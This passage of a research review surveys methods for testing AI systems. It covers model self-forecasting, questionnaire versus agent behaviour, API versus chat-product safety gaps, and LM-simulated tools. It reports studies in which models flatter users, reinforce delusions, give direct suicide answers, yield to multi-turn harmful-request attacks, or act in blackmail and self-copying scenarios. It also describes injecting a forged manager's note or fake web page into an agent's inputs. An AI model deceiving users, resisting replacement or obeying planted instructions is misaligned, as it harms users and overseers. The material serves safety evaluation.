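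Models might have such access but be unable to use it without training, so several groups have tried training them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an investigator model look for odd behaviour in other models' replies and then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Each experiment yields a yes-or-no question about whether a certain edit would change the model's behaviour.

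Training on these questions made models much better at answering new ones, including questions from a different source of conversations. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment, with examples about Llama, had the same result. The training seems to have taught facts about the target model that either model could learn.

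*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) also improved self-prediction through training and found no consistent sign that the gains came from privileged access. Models without this training can predict their own answers badly. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple maths problem. With a short misleading statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini did so in all 10. Yet when shown both versions of the problem, each model predicted that its answer would stay the same. A tester who asks whether a forged note from a manager would sway the refund agent could likewise get a wrong "no".

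Zeng and colleagues also warn that raw accuracy is misleading. If an edit changes a model's answer in 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. The problem is much worse for rare failures. If an agent makes a false claim in 35 of every 100,000 replies, it would be right 99.965% of the time by always predicting that it won't make one.

Other studies did find an advantage for self-prediction. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character, and these models did so more accurately than other models trained on the same facts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that outside models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its own explanations of its answers than when given explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones.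 Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) found an advantage when models predicted whether a hint had changed their answer. Li's team used the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues, who aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need more training before it appears across such varied behaviour.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a way to reconcile most of these findings. Similar models predict each other better, and a model is most similar to itself, so an advantage for self-prediction could come from similarity alone.

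They tested this on 21 open models. They asked each model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and every other model gave to the sentences. The more alike two models' probabilities were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of other models, even models that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training. A similar experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result. Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models from different families, so similarity could explain both papers' results.

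*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the slightly different view that models do predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require any awareness of their own processing. On either view, a tester who wants a forecast should ask the shop's own model if possible, and otherwise a closely related one.

The gain may be tiny, though, since Blandfort and Pawar measured an advantage of 0.02. They suggest that the type of question explains why their results look worse than those of Binder and colleagues. A model can work out the second character of a reply by starting to compute that reply, but no single computation contains the rate at which it gives in to customers, because that rate depends on many separate conversations.

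### Whether answers about scenarios apply to agents with tools

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to the whole approach. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do or what would be right. The results tell us about deployed agents only if the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody should assume this, because the two settings differ in four ways that are likely to affect behaviour:

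- **Inputs.** A description picks out the facts that matter. In their example, it tells a model that the company will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. A working agent would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office jokes and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, with no suggestion that it might copy itself.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire often offers a few ready-made options. An agent builds its own actions from many tool calls, each of which may look harmless.
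- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent has to deal with whatever its last action caused.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold adds memory and instructions for planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

Their evidence that these differences matter is uneven. One scaffold raised a model's success on a maths puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but that change in ability is little evidence of whether the model would break a rule. They also point out that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, but this is a problem for realistic tests too. Their best evidence comes from studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They concede that the evidence is preliminary.

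Blandfort and Pawar's results allow a rough check. When models saw the exact test items, their forecasts of their own behaviour scored an average of 0.31 on the five tests without tools and 0.14 on the four with tools, which fits the argument. But predictions based on other models' measured behaviour also fell, from 0.69 to 0.26, so agents with tools seem harder to predict by any method. In most of the tests with tools, the forecasting model also saw only the start of a long interaction.

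The best reply to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young is that a model's answers and its actions may depend on the same judgement. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, a game with hidden roles, and social science experiments. In some prompts they asked how likely something was, such as a patient having the disease, and in others they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. For the most capable models, the stated likelihoods predicted the decisions well, ranking cases correctly roughly 80–95% of the time. They were much worse predictors for weaker models. By analogy, if a capable model describes a refund claim as probably fraudulent, it will probably also decide against paying.

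This reply only partly answers the objection, because the decisions were also written answers to described cases, and the models had no tools. The models were also judging patients and players, which is easier to do without flattery than judging themselves. The reply does show that a capable model's answers can be consistent enough to be informative, but not that they predict what the model does with a payment tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a model used only in chat. To test a questionnaire, they suggest taking models known to misbehave in a certain way and checking whether it identifies them, across a range of scaffolds and situations. Without such a check, a good score on a questionnaire about refunds is very weak evidence that the refund agent is safe.

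### Using forecasts to choose what to test

Forecasts are still useful for suggesting scenarios to test. If the tester then runs the scenario, a bad suggestion only wastes a little time.

Blandfort and Pawar got more informative answers by describing two situations and asking in which one the model was more likely to misbehave. These answers had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 when they asked for a percentage. On the forbidden-tools test, where models asked for a percentage always answered zero, the correlation for the two-situation question was still 0.21. Asking about AI agents in general also makes the answers much less flattering.

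A model can also write the scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 turn short descriptions of a behaviour into concrete scenarios, then ran the tested models through them. For a set of extreme situations involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, the results had a correlation of 0.56 with behaviour on the original test, better than any other method. When GPT-5.5 also saw the original test material, the correlation fell to 0.27, because GPT-5.5 copied the format, an inbox full of emails, but usually left out the pressure that had made the models misbehave. The average correlation across all nine tests was only 0.14, so invented scenarios are not a reliable way to estimate failure rates.

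For the refund agent, a tester might ask several models how a customer could talk an agent past its $100 limit, have them compare the suggestions in pairs, and run the most promising ones. The tester would be wise to run a few low-ranked suggestions too, since forecasts this weak will often rank a dangerous scenario near the bottom. If the tester has access to the shop's model, there is little point in asking whether a forged manager's note would change its answer, because the tester can add the note and run the model. Karvonen and colleagues say that edits in their own prediction task can be tested directly too.

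## Testing the model through the API instead of the product

A tester who wants to run the real model usually calls it through the API. For some deployed systems, this is close to testing the system itself. If the shop built its refund agent on the API, a tester who calls the same model with the shop's system prompt is missing only what the shop added around it. But most people use these models through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which add a good deal between the model and the user. Five research teams have sent the same messages to chat products and to the APIs of the models underneath. They disagree about which route is safer, mostly because the answer depends on the product and the kind of failure.

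### What the product adds

| Addition | What an outside tester can do |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Copy it if the company publishes it, or use a version that circulates online |
| Settings for how random the replies are and how long the model reasons first | Try several values, without knowing the product's |
| Filters | Add a publicly available filter, which may not be the product's |
| Memory | Switch it off in the product where possible, or paste an invented history into the API call |
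| Search | Switch it off on both routes, or give the API model a search tool |
| Routing, which decides which model answers | Note the model name that the product displays |
| Silent updates to any of these | Test both routes at the same time |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to copy. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic publishes the prompts it uses in Claude and says it applies none by default through the API. xAI publishes the prompt for its chatbot Grok, but OpenAI and Meta don't publish theirs.

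Filters are harder to account for. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University test of four chat products, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) point out that Meta and Google have released filters for other developers but don't disclose whether their own assistants use them. A tester can see when a product blocks a conversation, but if a filter rewrites an answer, the tester sees only the new version and can't tell whether the model wrote it.

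Because of routing, several models can answer in one chat window. Steel and colleagues' free ChatGPT account got the small GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%, and ChatGPT sometimes switched from the larger model to the smaller one mid-conversation. Kirgis and Hawriluk note that OpenAI has said it may send sensitive conversations to a different model, possibly one that reasons first, and they found no sign that the API does the same.

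Search can change an answer in unexpected ways. Cantor and colleagues quote evasive replies, including one apologising that "my search came up empty". A model without a search tool is unlikely to fail like that.

None of the five studies measures the effect of memory. The researchers started fresh conversations and suppressed memory where they could, which made the comparison cleaner but removed a feature that real users have. The studies also don't cover agents with tools, where a test would have to reproduce the scaffold as well.

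### Adding the system prompt back

Wang and colleagues tested whether adding a reconstructed system prompt would bring the API's scores closer to the product's, using five models and nine tests. The prompt barely narrowed the average difference, from 6.5 percentage points to 6.4. It did make the API less consistent, and so more like the product. Two runs on the same question agreed 97.2% of the time without the prompt and 95.4% with it, compared with 94.8% for the product.

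Some scores moved a lot in each direction, which the averages don't show. The most safety-relevant of the nine tests measures sycophancy with pairs of forum posts about a personal dispute. The writer is in the right in the original post and in the wrong in the altered one. A model that takes the writer's side both times is agreeing with whoever asks. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model did not do this.

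| Model | API | API with reconstructed prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The prompt brought GPT 5.4's API score within about two points of the product's. It moved Opus's score away from the product's and pushed Gemini's past it. Averaged over the five models, the gap between API and product grew from 10.6 points without the prompt to 11.3 with it, so a tester who had tried only GPT 5.4 would have concluded that the method works.

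On a test of completing everyday sentences, GPT 5.3 scored 88% with no system prompt, 63% with the reconstructed prompt, and 91% in the product. An inaccurate prompt can make a stand-in less like the product than no prompt would, so a tester who has to guess the prompt should run the test with and without it and report both results.

Other settings didn't explain the gap either. Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of the replies for four models on two tests, and accuracy didn't change detectably in any of the eight cases. Varying the amount of reasoning detectably changed accuracy in one case out of eight.

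### Where the product was safer, and where it was less safe

The products' advantage over the API was largest on openly dangerous questions. Over three days in March 2026, Cantor and colleagues asked five models 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each model 100 times through the API and 100 times through the product. They counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information on what the question asked instead of refusing or only pointing to help. On the six questions that clinicians had rated riskiest to answer, 24.8% of API replies were direct, compared with 4.6% of product replies.

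Adding up their results question by question gives a less tidy picture:

| Model | Very high risk, API (of 600) | Very high risk, product (of 600) | High risk, API (of 500) | High risk, product (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | 35 | 307 | 203 |
| Claude | 289 | 0 | 477 | 303 |
| Grok | 258 | 16 | 494 | 88 |
| Gemini | 95 | 86 | 324 | 426 |
| Llama | 100 | 1 | 400 | 189 |

Claude, Grok and Llama were far more cautious in the product than through the API, while Gemini's product was less cautious than its API on the high-risk questions. ChatGPT's results should worry testers most. Over all 30 questions, its product gave fewer direct answers than its API (63% against 67%), so it looks slightly safer. But on the most dangerous questions, the API gave one direct answer in 600 attempts and the product gave 35, so an API test would have suggested that this failure almost never happens.

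A direct answer can be a good one, as Cantor and colleagues stress. When the writer of the message reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly every time through the API and never through the product. A clinician would want a direct answer to that message, as long as it included a crisis line. So some of the caution in these products consists of declining to engage with people who ask for help.

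Steel and colleagues put the models under more pressure by having an attacking model open each conversation on a harmless topic and push towards a harmful request over as many as 20 turns, in English or French. The requests covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill, including self-harm, terrorism and the bullying of children. Each route, API or app, had 60 usable conversations. ChatGPT produced the harmful content in 62% of them through the API and 38% in the app. Gemini did so in 62% through the API and 67% in the app, and Claude in one conversation through the API and four in the app. The differences for Gemini and Claude are small enough to be due to chance.

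Meta's assistant had no public API at the time, so Steel and colleagues could test only the app. It produced harmful content in just 5% of conversations, largely because a filter cut off 87% of them, mostly in reaction to the harmless opening messages. Nobody could have predicted either number by testing the underlying model, and the 5% figure alone would not have shown how indiscriminate the filter was.

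Long conversations about delusions gave mixed results even for models from one company. Kirgis and Hawriluk tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the product, using 14 opening messages, such as a user's claim that lifts and hallway lights were responding to their thoughts. Another model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. This produced 56 conversations, and research assistants pasted the messages into the product by hand. Two graders marked each reply for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

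For GPT-4o, negative behaviour totalled 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in the product. For GPT-5 the totals were 1.95 and 2.26, so the product was slightly worse, though with 14 conversations on each side that difference could easily be chance. Testing through the API ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the improvement. GPT-4o's total was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times GPT-5's in the product.

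Conversation length also mattered. In the early turns, GPT-4o reinforced delusions much more through the API than through the product, but after about turn 15 the two behaved similarly. A tester who stopped after five turns would have missed that the product's protection wore off.

Six of the seven systems that Wang and colleagues tested were more sycophantic in the product than through the API, siding with the writer more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap in the study, avoiding sycophancy on 72.6% of pairs through the API and 44.2% in the product. Six of the seven also did worse in the product on a test of social stereotypes. GPT 5.3 was the exception on both tests. Across all nine tests, most of which measure ability rather than safety, systems scored 3.4 points higher on average through the API, and the product scored higher in only seven of the 63 combinations of system and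 test.

The remaining study offers the weakest evidence. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT by both routes in October 2025, and asked several judges which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more filtered or hedged. They conclude that the web versions are consistently more restrictive. It depends a lot on the judge:

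| Judge | Gemini: product more moderated / API more moderated | ChatGPT: product more moderated / API more moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

If the route made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight, and the human splits were even closer to equal. Only Claude Haiku's judgments showed a large gap. A separate classifier, labelling replies one at a time, marked 89% of Gemini's API replies as moderated and 78% of its product replies, the reverse of the main finding. Lipphardt and colleagues also collected only one reply per statement and route, so they couldn't measure how often replies from the same route would differ. Their study supports caution about automated judges more strongly than it supports conclusions about products.

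### Why one correction can't cover both directions

The same fixed adjustment would not convert API results into product results for both ChatGPT and Gemini. Based on Steel and colleagues' figures, one would have to subtract 24 points for ChatGPT and add five for Gemini.

Adjusting the API results separately for each product doesn't solve the problem. On Cantor and colleagues' high-risk questions, ChatGPT answered directly 61% of the time through the API but 41% in the product. On their very-high-risk questions, the rate rose from 0.2% through the API to 5.8% in the product. No single adjustment for ChatGPT can correct both rates, whether it is added or multiplied, because the first must be lowered and the second raised.

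Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Cantor's team and Wang's team both tested in the first half of 2026, shows the same thing across two kinds of failure. The product was much safer than the API on dangerous questions about suicide, but about 11 points more sycophantic in personal disputes. One plausible reason is that a company aims its filters and crisis instructions at topics it can recognise, which don't include personal disputes such as a quarrel between flatmates. That would explain why the protection doesn't extend to sycophancy, but not why the product is more sycophantic than the API. The circulated system prompt doesn't explain the increase either, because it barely changed Sonnet's sycophancy score.

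An adjustment to the API results might predict one kind of failure in one product for a short period. But to work out the adjustment, the tester would have to measure that failure in the product itself, and would then no longer need to predict it.

### Whether both routes served the same model

Companies don't disclose exactly which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, answers in the chat window. This is a serious objection to all of these comparisons, because any difference between the API and the product may come only from their using different models.

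The five teams handled this differently, and none could settle it. Wang and colleagues used paid accounts, selected the model by name and sent each question by both routes within seconds, so that an update couldn't fall between the two. They also compared three accounts per company on the stereotype test, in case different users got different models, and found no significant differences. But the three ChatGPT accounts ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%, a wider spread than the 2.5-point gap between GPT 5.3's API and product on that test. Wang and colleagues call the unknown checkpoint a central limitation.

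Kirgis and Hawriluk used API models that OpenAI offers for this purpose. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5 version "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". This is the best match available to outsiders, but they have to take OpenAI's word for it. The same model can also behave differently if OpenAI reduces its numerical precision, fine-tunes it further or uses different filters around it.

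Cantor and colleagues reached four of their five models through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. They compared some of the Claude replies with replies from Anthropic's own API to check whether the cloud service had added a filter. This is a sensible check of the API, but it can't show which model the chat window used. Lipphardt and colleagues matched the models by name and collected all their data within a week.

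Only Steel and colleagues report which models the apps indicated they were using, and the objection was justified. Claude's app ran Haiku 4.5, the same model they had tested through the API. Gemini's app used the matching model 60% of the time and a lighter one otherwise. ChatGPT's app never used the model they had tested, GPT-5.3-chat, which falls between the two models it did use. The researchers therefore decline to say whether ChatGPT's lower rate of harmful content came from its protections or from the change of model.

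A different checkpoint alone could produce many of the gaps between API and product results. Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, both tested through the API, differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring direction. GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 5.0 points higher through the API than in the product. They present the comparison to show how much the product matters, but an undisclosed swap of one version for another could also account for a gap of that size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 289 direct answers to the most dangerous questions by one route and none by the other, and a filter or a system prompt is a likelier cause of that difference than a change of version.

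The cause of the gap doesn't matter to a tester who wants to predict the product's behaviour. Users get whatever model the company serves them, so an API test of a different model is a poor stand-in. The cause does matter to someone trying to fix the problem. It also matters to developers, because a chat product can be a misleading stand-in for a system built on the API. Suppose the shop's manager sees Claude handle a distressed customer carefully in the chat window, then builds the refund agent on the API. The care may have come from the product, in which case the agent won't have it.

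Even if an API test matches the product perfectly, the match may not last. Kirgis and Hawriluk compared their GPT-5 results from October 2025 with an earlier test from August that used the same 14 opening messages and the same API model name. In August, negative behaviour was about ten times as strong as positive behaviour. By October, positive behaviour was stronger by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same. The August test would therefore have been a poor guide to GPT-5's behaviour two months later, even through the API.

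The overall failure rate can also stay about the same after an update while individual failures change. When Gemini's app moved to a new version during their study, Steel and colleagues repeated all the API tests on it. The overall rate of harmful content barely changed, going from 58% to 62%. But attacks seeking self-harm content went from succeeding 10 times in 12 to 4 in 12, while attacks seeking bullying messages went from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. A tester therefore needs to recheck each failure separately after an update.

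Cantor and colleagues suggest that companies offer a stable test version of their chat products. OpenAI's special API models are a step in that direction, but GPT-4o's results show that using the same model as the product isn't enough. The test version would also need the product's prompt, filters and routing.

### When API testing is good enough

API testing is sound when the deployed system uses the API and the tester has its real system prompt. The shop's own staff are in this position. They should call a dated version of the model if the company offers one, since a name ending in "latest" can point to a different model next month.

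Testing through the API also works for telling apart systems that differ a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' study, the API and the product ranked the seven systems almost identically on a test of expert knowledge, where scores ran from about 12% to 63% (a correlation of 0.96). On a test of academic subjects, where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, the rankings barely correlated (0.11). Sometimes the order reversed, as when Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku by five points through the API on a test of working out what a sentence refers to, but was slightly behind in the product.

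Testers can search for failures cheaply through the API, then try them on the product. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API calls for their whole audit. But this search finds only what the API model does, and the ChatGPT product gave dangerous answers that the API almost never gave.

API results alone shouldn't support a claim about how often a chat product fails, which of two similar products is safer, or whether a product is free of some failure. For those, the tester needs at least a small sample from the product. A hundred chats is a reasonable start:

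1. Pick 50 messages that made the model fail through the API, and 50 equally risky ones that it handled well.
2. Send all 100 to the product, each in a fresh chat, and send them through the API twice more on the same day.
3. Write down the date, the type of account, the model name on the screen and whether the product searched the web.
4. Have someone grade the replies without knowing which route they came from.
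5. Compare the routes separately for each kind of failure.

The 50 messages that the API model handled well are included because of results like ChatGPT's. Fifty product chats spread across the six most dangerous questions from Cantor and colleagues would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one direct answer.

The messages need a fresh run through the API because messages chosen because the model failed on them once will tend to produce fewer failures the next time, whatever the route. Reusing the old results would make the product look safer than it is. The second API run shows how much results vary between runs through the same route, which can be a lot. When Steel and colleagues repeated an attack with the same goal on the same system, whether it succeeded changed between attempts in 27% of cases.

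Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and a hundred chats fit within that limit. A person can also run them by hand, as Lipphardt and colleagues did with 200 chats after the chat products blocked their software.

A sample of this size can detect only large gaps. If about 30% of replies fail, the check is likely to detect a difference between the routes only if it is around 18 points or more. It would probably have detected Claude Haiku's 28-point gap in sycophancy. To detect a gap of 3.4 points, the average in Wang and colleagues' study, a tester would need about 2,800 chats per route, or somewhat fewer because both routes get the same messages.

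If the sample shows a clear gap between the API and the product, the tester should report the product's results and treat the API's as suggestions for what to try next. If it doesn't, the tester can report no large gap on these messages at the moment. Rerunning 20 of them every few weeks, and whenever the model name on the screen changes, gives some warning if a large gap appears later.

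## Simulating the agent's tools, files and users

An API test shows how the shop's model replies to a message. But the refund agent also looks up orders and pays out money, and its next action depends on the order record, the payment service's response and the customer's reaction. Coding agents depend even more on their environment. Williams and colleagues note that a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation.

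An untested agent connected to the live payment service may lose real money, which is the harm the tester wants to prevent, but without any tools it can't do anything worth testing. Exact copies of every outside system would avoid both problems, but Williams and colleagues say that building them can be practically infeasible. So testers fake some of the tools, often with a tool simulator, a language model that invents the results of tool calls.

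### One refund, step by step

A tool simulator typically receives a description of the tool, the agent's call and the conversation so far. It writes a result in the right format, and the scaffold passes that result to the agent as if the tool had run.

Suppose a customer wants $40 back for a broken kettle, and the shop's rules require the agent to check that a refund has gone through before ending the chat.

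| Step | Agent's tool call | Simulated result | What the shop's real tools would return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4417 | Kettle, $40, delivered, not refunded | The same |
| 2 | Refund $40 on order 4417 | Refund accepted | The same |
| 3 | Look up order 4417 | Kettle, $40, delivered, not refunded | Kettle, $40, delivered, refunded in full |
| 4 | Refund $40 on order 4417 | Refund accepted | Nothing, because the agent would have ended the chat |

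Each simulated result looks plausible by itself, but the result at step 3 doesn't reflect the refund that the simulator had just accepted. This gives the agent evidence that the payment failed, so it pays again. The tester then records a double refund that the shop's real tools wouldn't have caused.

A simulator can also hide a real failure. Suppose a fault in the shop's payment tool makes it issue a refund twice if an agent calls it twice. A simulator that has no data on this tool will probably reply "already refunded" to the second call, as a payment service that was working properly would.

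Long tasks give the simulator more chances to go wrong. If each result has a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier one, a task with 200 tool calls has an 87% chance of containing at least one contradiction.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make this kind of mistake. It ran 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments to find out what each one did. It then gave seven leading models the starting data, the call and the tool's source code, and asked them for the tool's reply and every change to the data. The models got the resulting data right 99–100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but exactly right only 10–23% of the time when it changed something.

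A refund might change the order's status, the amount repaid and the payment log. On calls that made three to six changes, the models got the data right 8.5–17.5% of the time. They often left out side effects, such as the log entry. They were much better at writing the tool's reply. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models wrote exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. At step 2, for example, the reply "refund accepted" was correct, but the order record didn't change.

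These figures probably exaggerate the number of harmful mistakes. Liu and colleagues required an exact match, and some of the data included clock times that no simulator could have predicted. Their main results also come from models answering without reasoning first. But they gave the models the tool's code and a complete record of the starting data, and many simulators have neither.

### ToolEmu and its human check

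*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of testing, called ToolEmu. Until then, testing a banking agent safely meant programming an imitation bank and setting up fake accounts. ToolEmu instead used GPT-4 to simulate the bank from only a written specification of the bank's tools. This let Ruan and colleagues cover 311 tools in 36 toolkits. No safe test version existed for 30 of the toolkits, and seven of those, such as one for controlling traffic, had no real public equivalent.

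Each of the 144 test cases leaves out something important. In one, a user asks an agent to delete files to free disk space but doesn't say which ones. A careful agent would delete temporary files or ask first, while a careless one might run a command that wipes the whole disk. GPT-4 also read the finished transcripts and flagged the dangerous ones.

Ruan and colleagues built two versions of the simulator. The standard version generates plausible results. The adversarial version also gets a note about what could go wrong in each case, and arranges the circumstances to make that failure more likely.

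People then checked the flagged failures. They counted a failure as true if someone could reproduce the situation with real tools and the agent's behaviour was a genuine risk. Of the failures flagged with the standard simulator, 72.5% were true, compared with 68.8% for the adversarial one. But the adversarial simulator found true failures in more of the test cases, 50.0% compared with 39.6%.

Next they tried to reproduce seven failures on a real virtual machine, which is an isolated computer running as software, and six happened again. Setting up the real versions took eight hours, compared with 15 minutes in ToolEmu. With only seven cases, the true reproduction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. All seven also involved a command line, and GPT-4's training data presumably contained many examples of command-line use but much less about the shop's private payment tool.

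The human check supports using ToolEmu to find failures, but not to estimate how often they happen. The checkers decided only whether a situation could occur. They also looked only at failures that ToolEmu had flagged, so the 72.5% doesn't cover the ones it missed. Ruan and colleagues describe ToolEmu as an aid to human testers rather than a replacement for them.

### Running some of the tools for real

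Testers can avoid many of these errors by simulating less. If they have a tool's source code, they can often run it on a copy of the data. The shop's developers could fill a copy of the order database with invented orders and connect the payment function to it. The lookup at step 3 would then return the right answer, because a real database would have recorded the refund. The shopping tests in τ-bench work this way.

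A working copy of a tool can still be more reliable than the real one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test environment with a real file system, database and local web server, in which researchers can trigger nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database or a response containing only part of the requested data. How the agents failed depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. A tester who replaces every fault with the same vague error message may therefore miss the faults that cause trouble.

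Simulators tend to produce such messages when they have only a tool's documentation to work from. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. The simulator with only the documentation returned generic errors instead of the server's specific codes. A simulator built from observations of the tools' behaviour produced replies about three times as similar to the real ones on two standard measures of text similarity.

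Testers can also use a real service and fake only the part that matters. *SafeSearch* keeps the agent's real search results and adds one fake web page to the first search. The agent can ignore the page or search again. When building the test set, the researchers ran each case on a baseline agent with and without the page, and kept only the cases in which the agent misbehaved with the page but not without it. This makes it much easier to attribute a failure to the page. A refund tester could do the same by adding one forged manager's note to otherwise ordinary order records.

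Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety tests for agents and concluded that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe agents appear. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) suggests increasing the realism in stages. Testers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to test versions of the real applications, and only then let the agent do limited real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

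### OpenAI's simulator for coding agents

Williams and colleagues tried to make a tool simulator realistic enough for one of the hardest cases, OpenAI's own employees using its coding agent, Codex. They ran a deployment simulation on about 120,000 past coding sessions for which they still had the complete code. A newer model, GPT-5.5, continued each session, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

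- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and if the call is similar, it can adapt the old result. This also preserves real faults, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Williams and colleagues say unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so it matters that the simulation includes them.
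- **A matching copy of the code.** The simulator gets the project's files as they were at the time, in an isolated container. If a command needs nothing from outside, the simulator can run it and return the actual output.
- **A database of past tool calls.** The simulator can look up how a given tool responded in other sessions, which helps it get the format and the level of detail right.
- **Read-only access to live services.** The simulator can look up what a real service contains but can't change it.

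To simulate the refund agent's tools, files and users, a language model would have last month's chat, a copy of the order database, a log of past payment responses and permission to view live orders. These help mostly by replacing invented details with real ones, so the model only has to fill the gaps.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a session and two continuations of it in random order, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picked the simulated one instead. The rate was 11.6% without the four kinds of help and 49.5% with all of them. Each kind appeared to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

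### Why 50% is parity, and what it leaves open

A judge that can't tell the two continuations apart will pick the simulated one about half the time, so the target is 50%. The judge picked the simulated continuation in only 11.6% of pairs, which means it still identified the real one in the other 88.4%.

A rate far above 50% would also be a bad sign. If the judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one 80% of the time, the simulation would have some recognisable feature that the judge mistook for a sign of authenticity, such as unusually tidy error messages. Reversing the judge's answers would then identify the real continuation 80% of the time.

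Reaching parity doesn't prove that the two environments are the same, because a better judge might still find a difference. Williams and colleagues tried to strengthen the judge by having AI agents alternately improve the simulator's prompt and the judge's over eight rounds. But the judge and the simulator were based on the same model, so both may have been wrong in the same ways about what tool output looks like.

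GPT-5.4 produced the real continuations and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, and the judge couldn't use that difference to tell them apart either. Developers run these simulations partly because a new model may fail more or less often than the old one, and the judge's inability to tell the two models' sessions apart is poor evidence that their failure rates are equal.

Rare failures also barely affect the win rate, for the same reason they barely affect a Turing test. If the refund agent pays twice in 30 of every 100,000 real chats and never in the simulation, a judge that spots every double refund but otherwise guesses would lower the win rate by only 0.015 percentage points. That is too little to detect even with 120,000 pairs.

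Williams and colleagues also compared failure rates directly. They had GPT-5.4 continue its own past sessions in the simulated environment, and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real sessions. This is better evidence than the win rate, but the test favours the simulator, because a model continuing its own session will often make the same tool calls as before, and the simulator can then reuse the recorded results. They acknowledge that the original session helps less when a new model takes a very different path. Realistic simulated tools matter for forecasting too, since most of their largest errors in predicting ChatGPT's failure rates seem to have come from differences between the test environment and the real one.

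### Dish: a real scaffold with invented results

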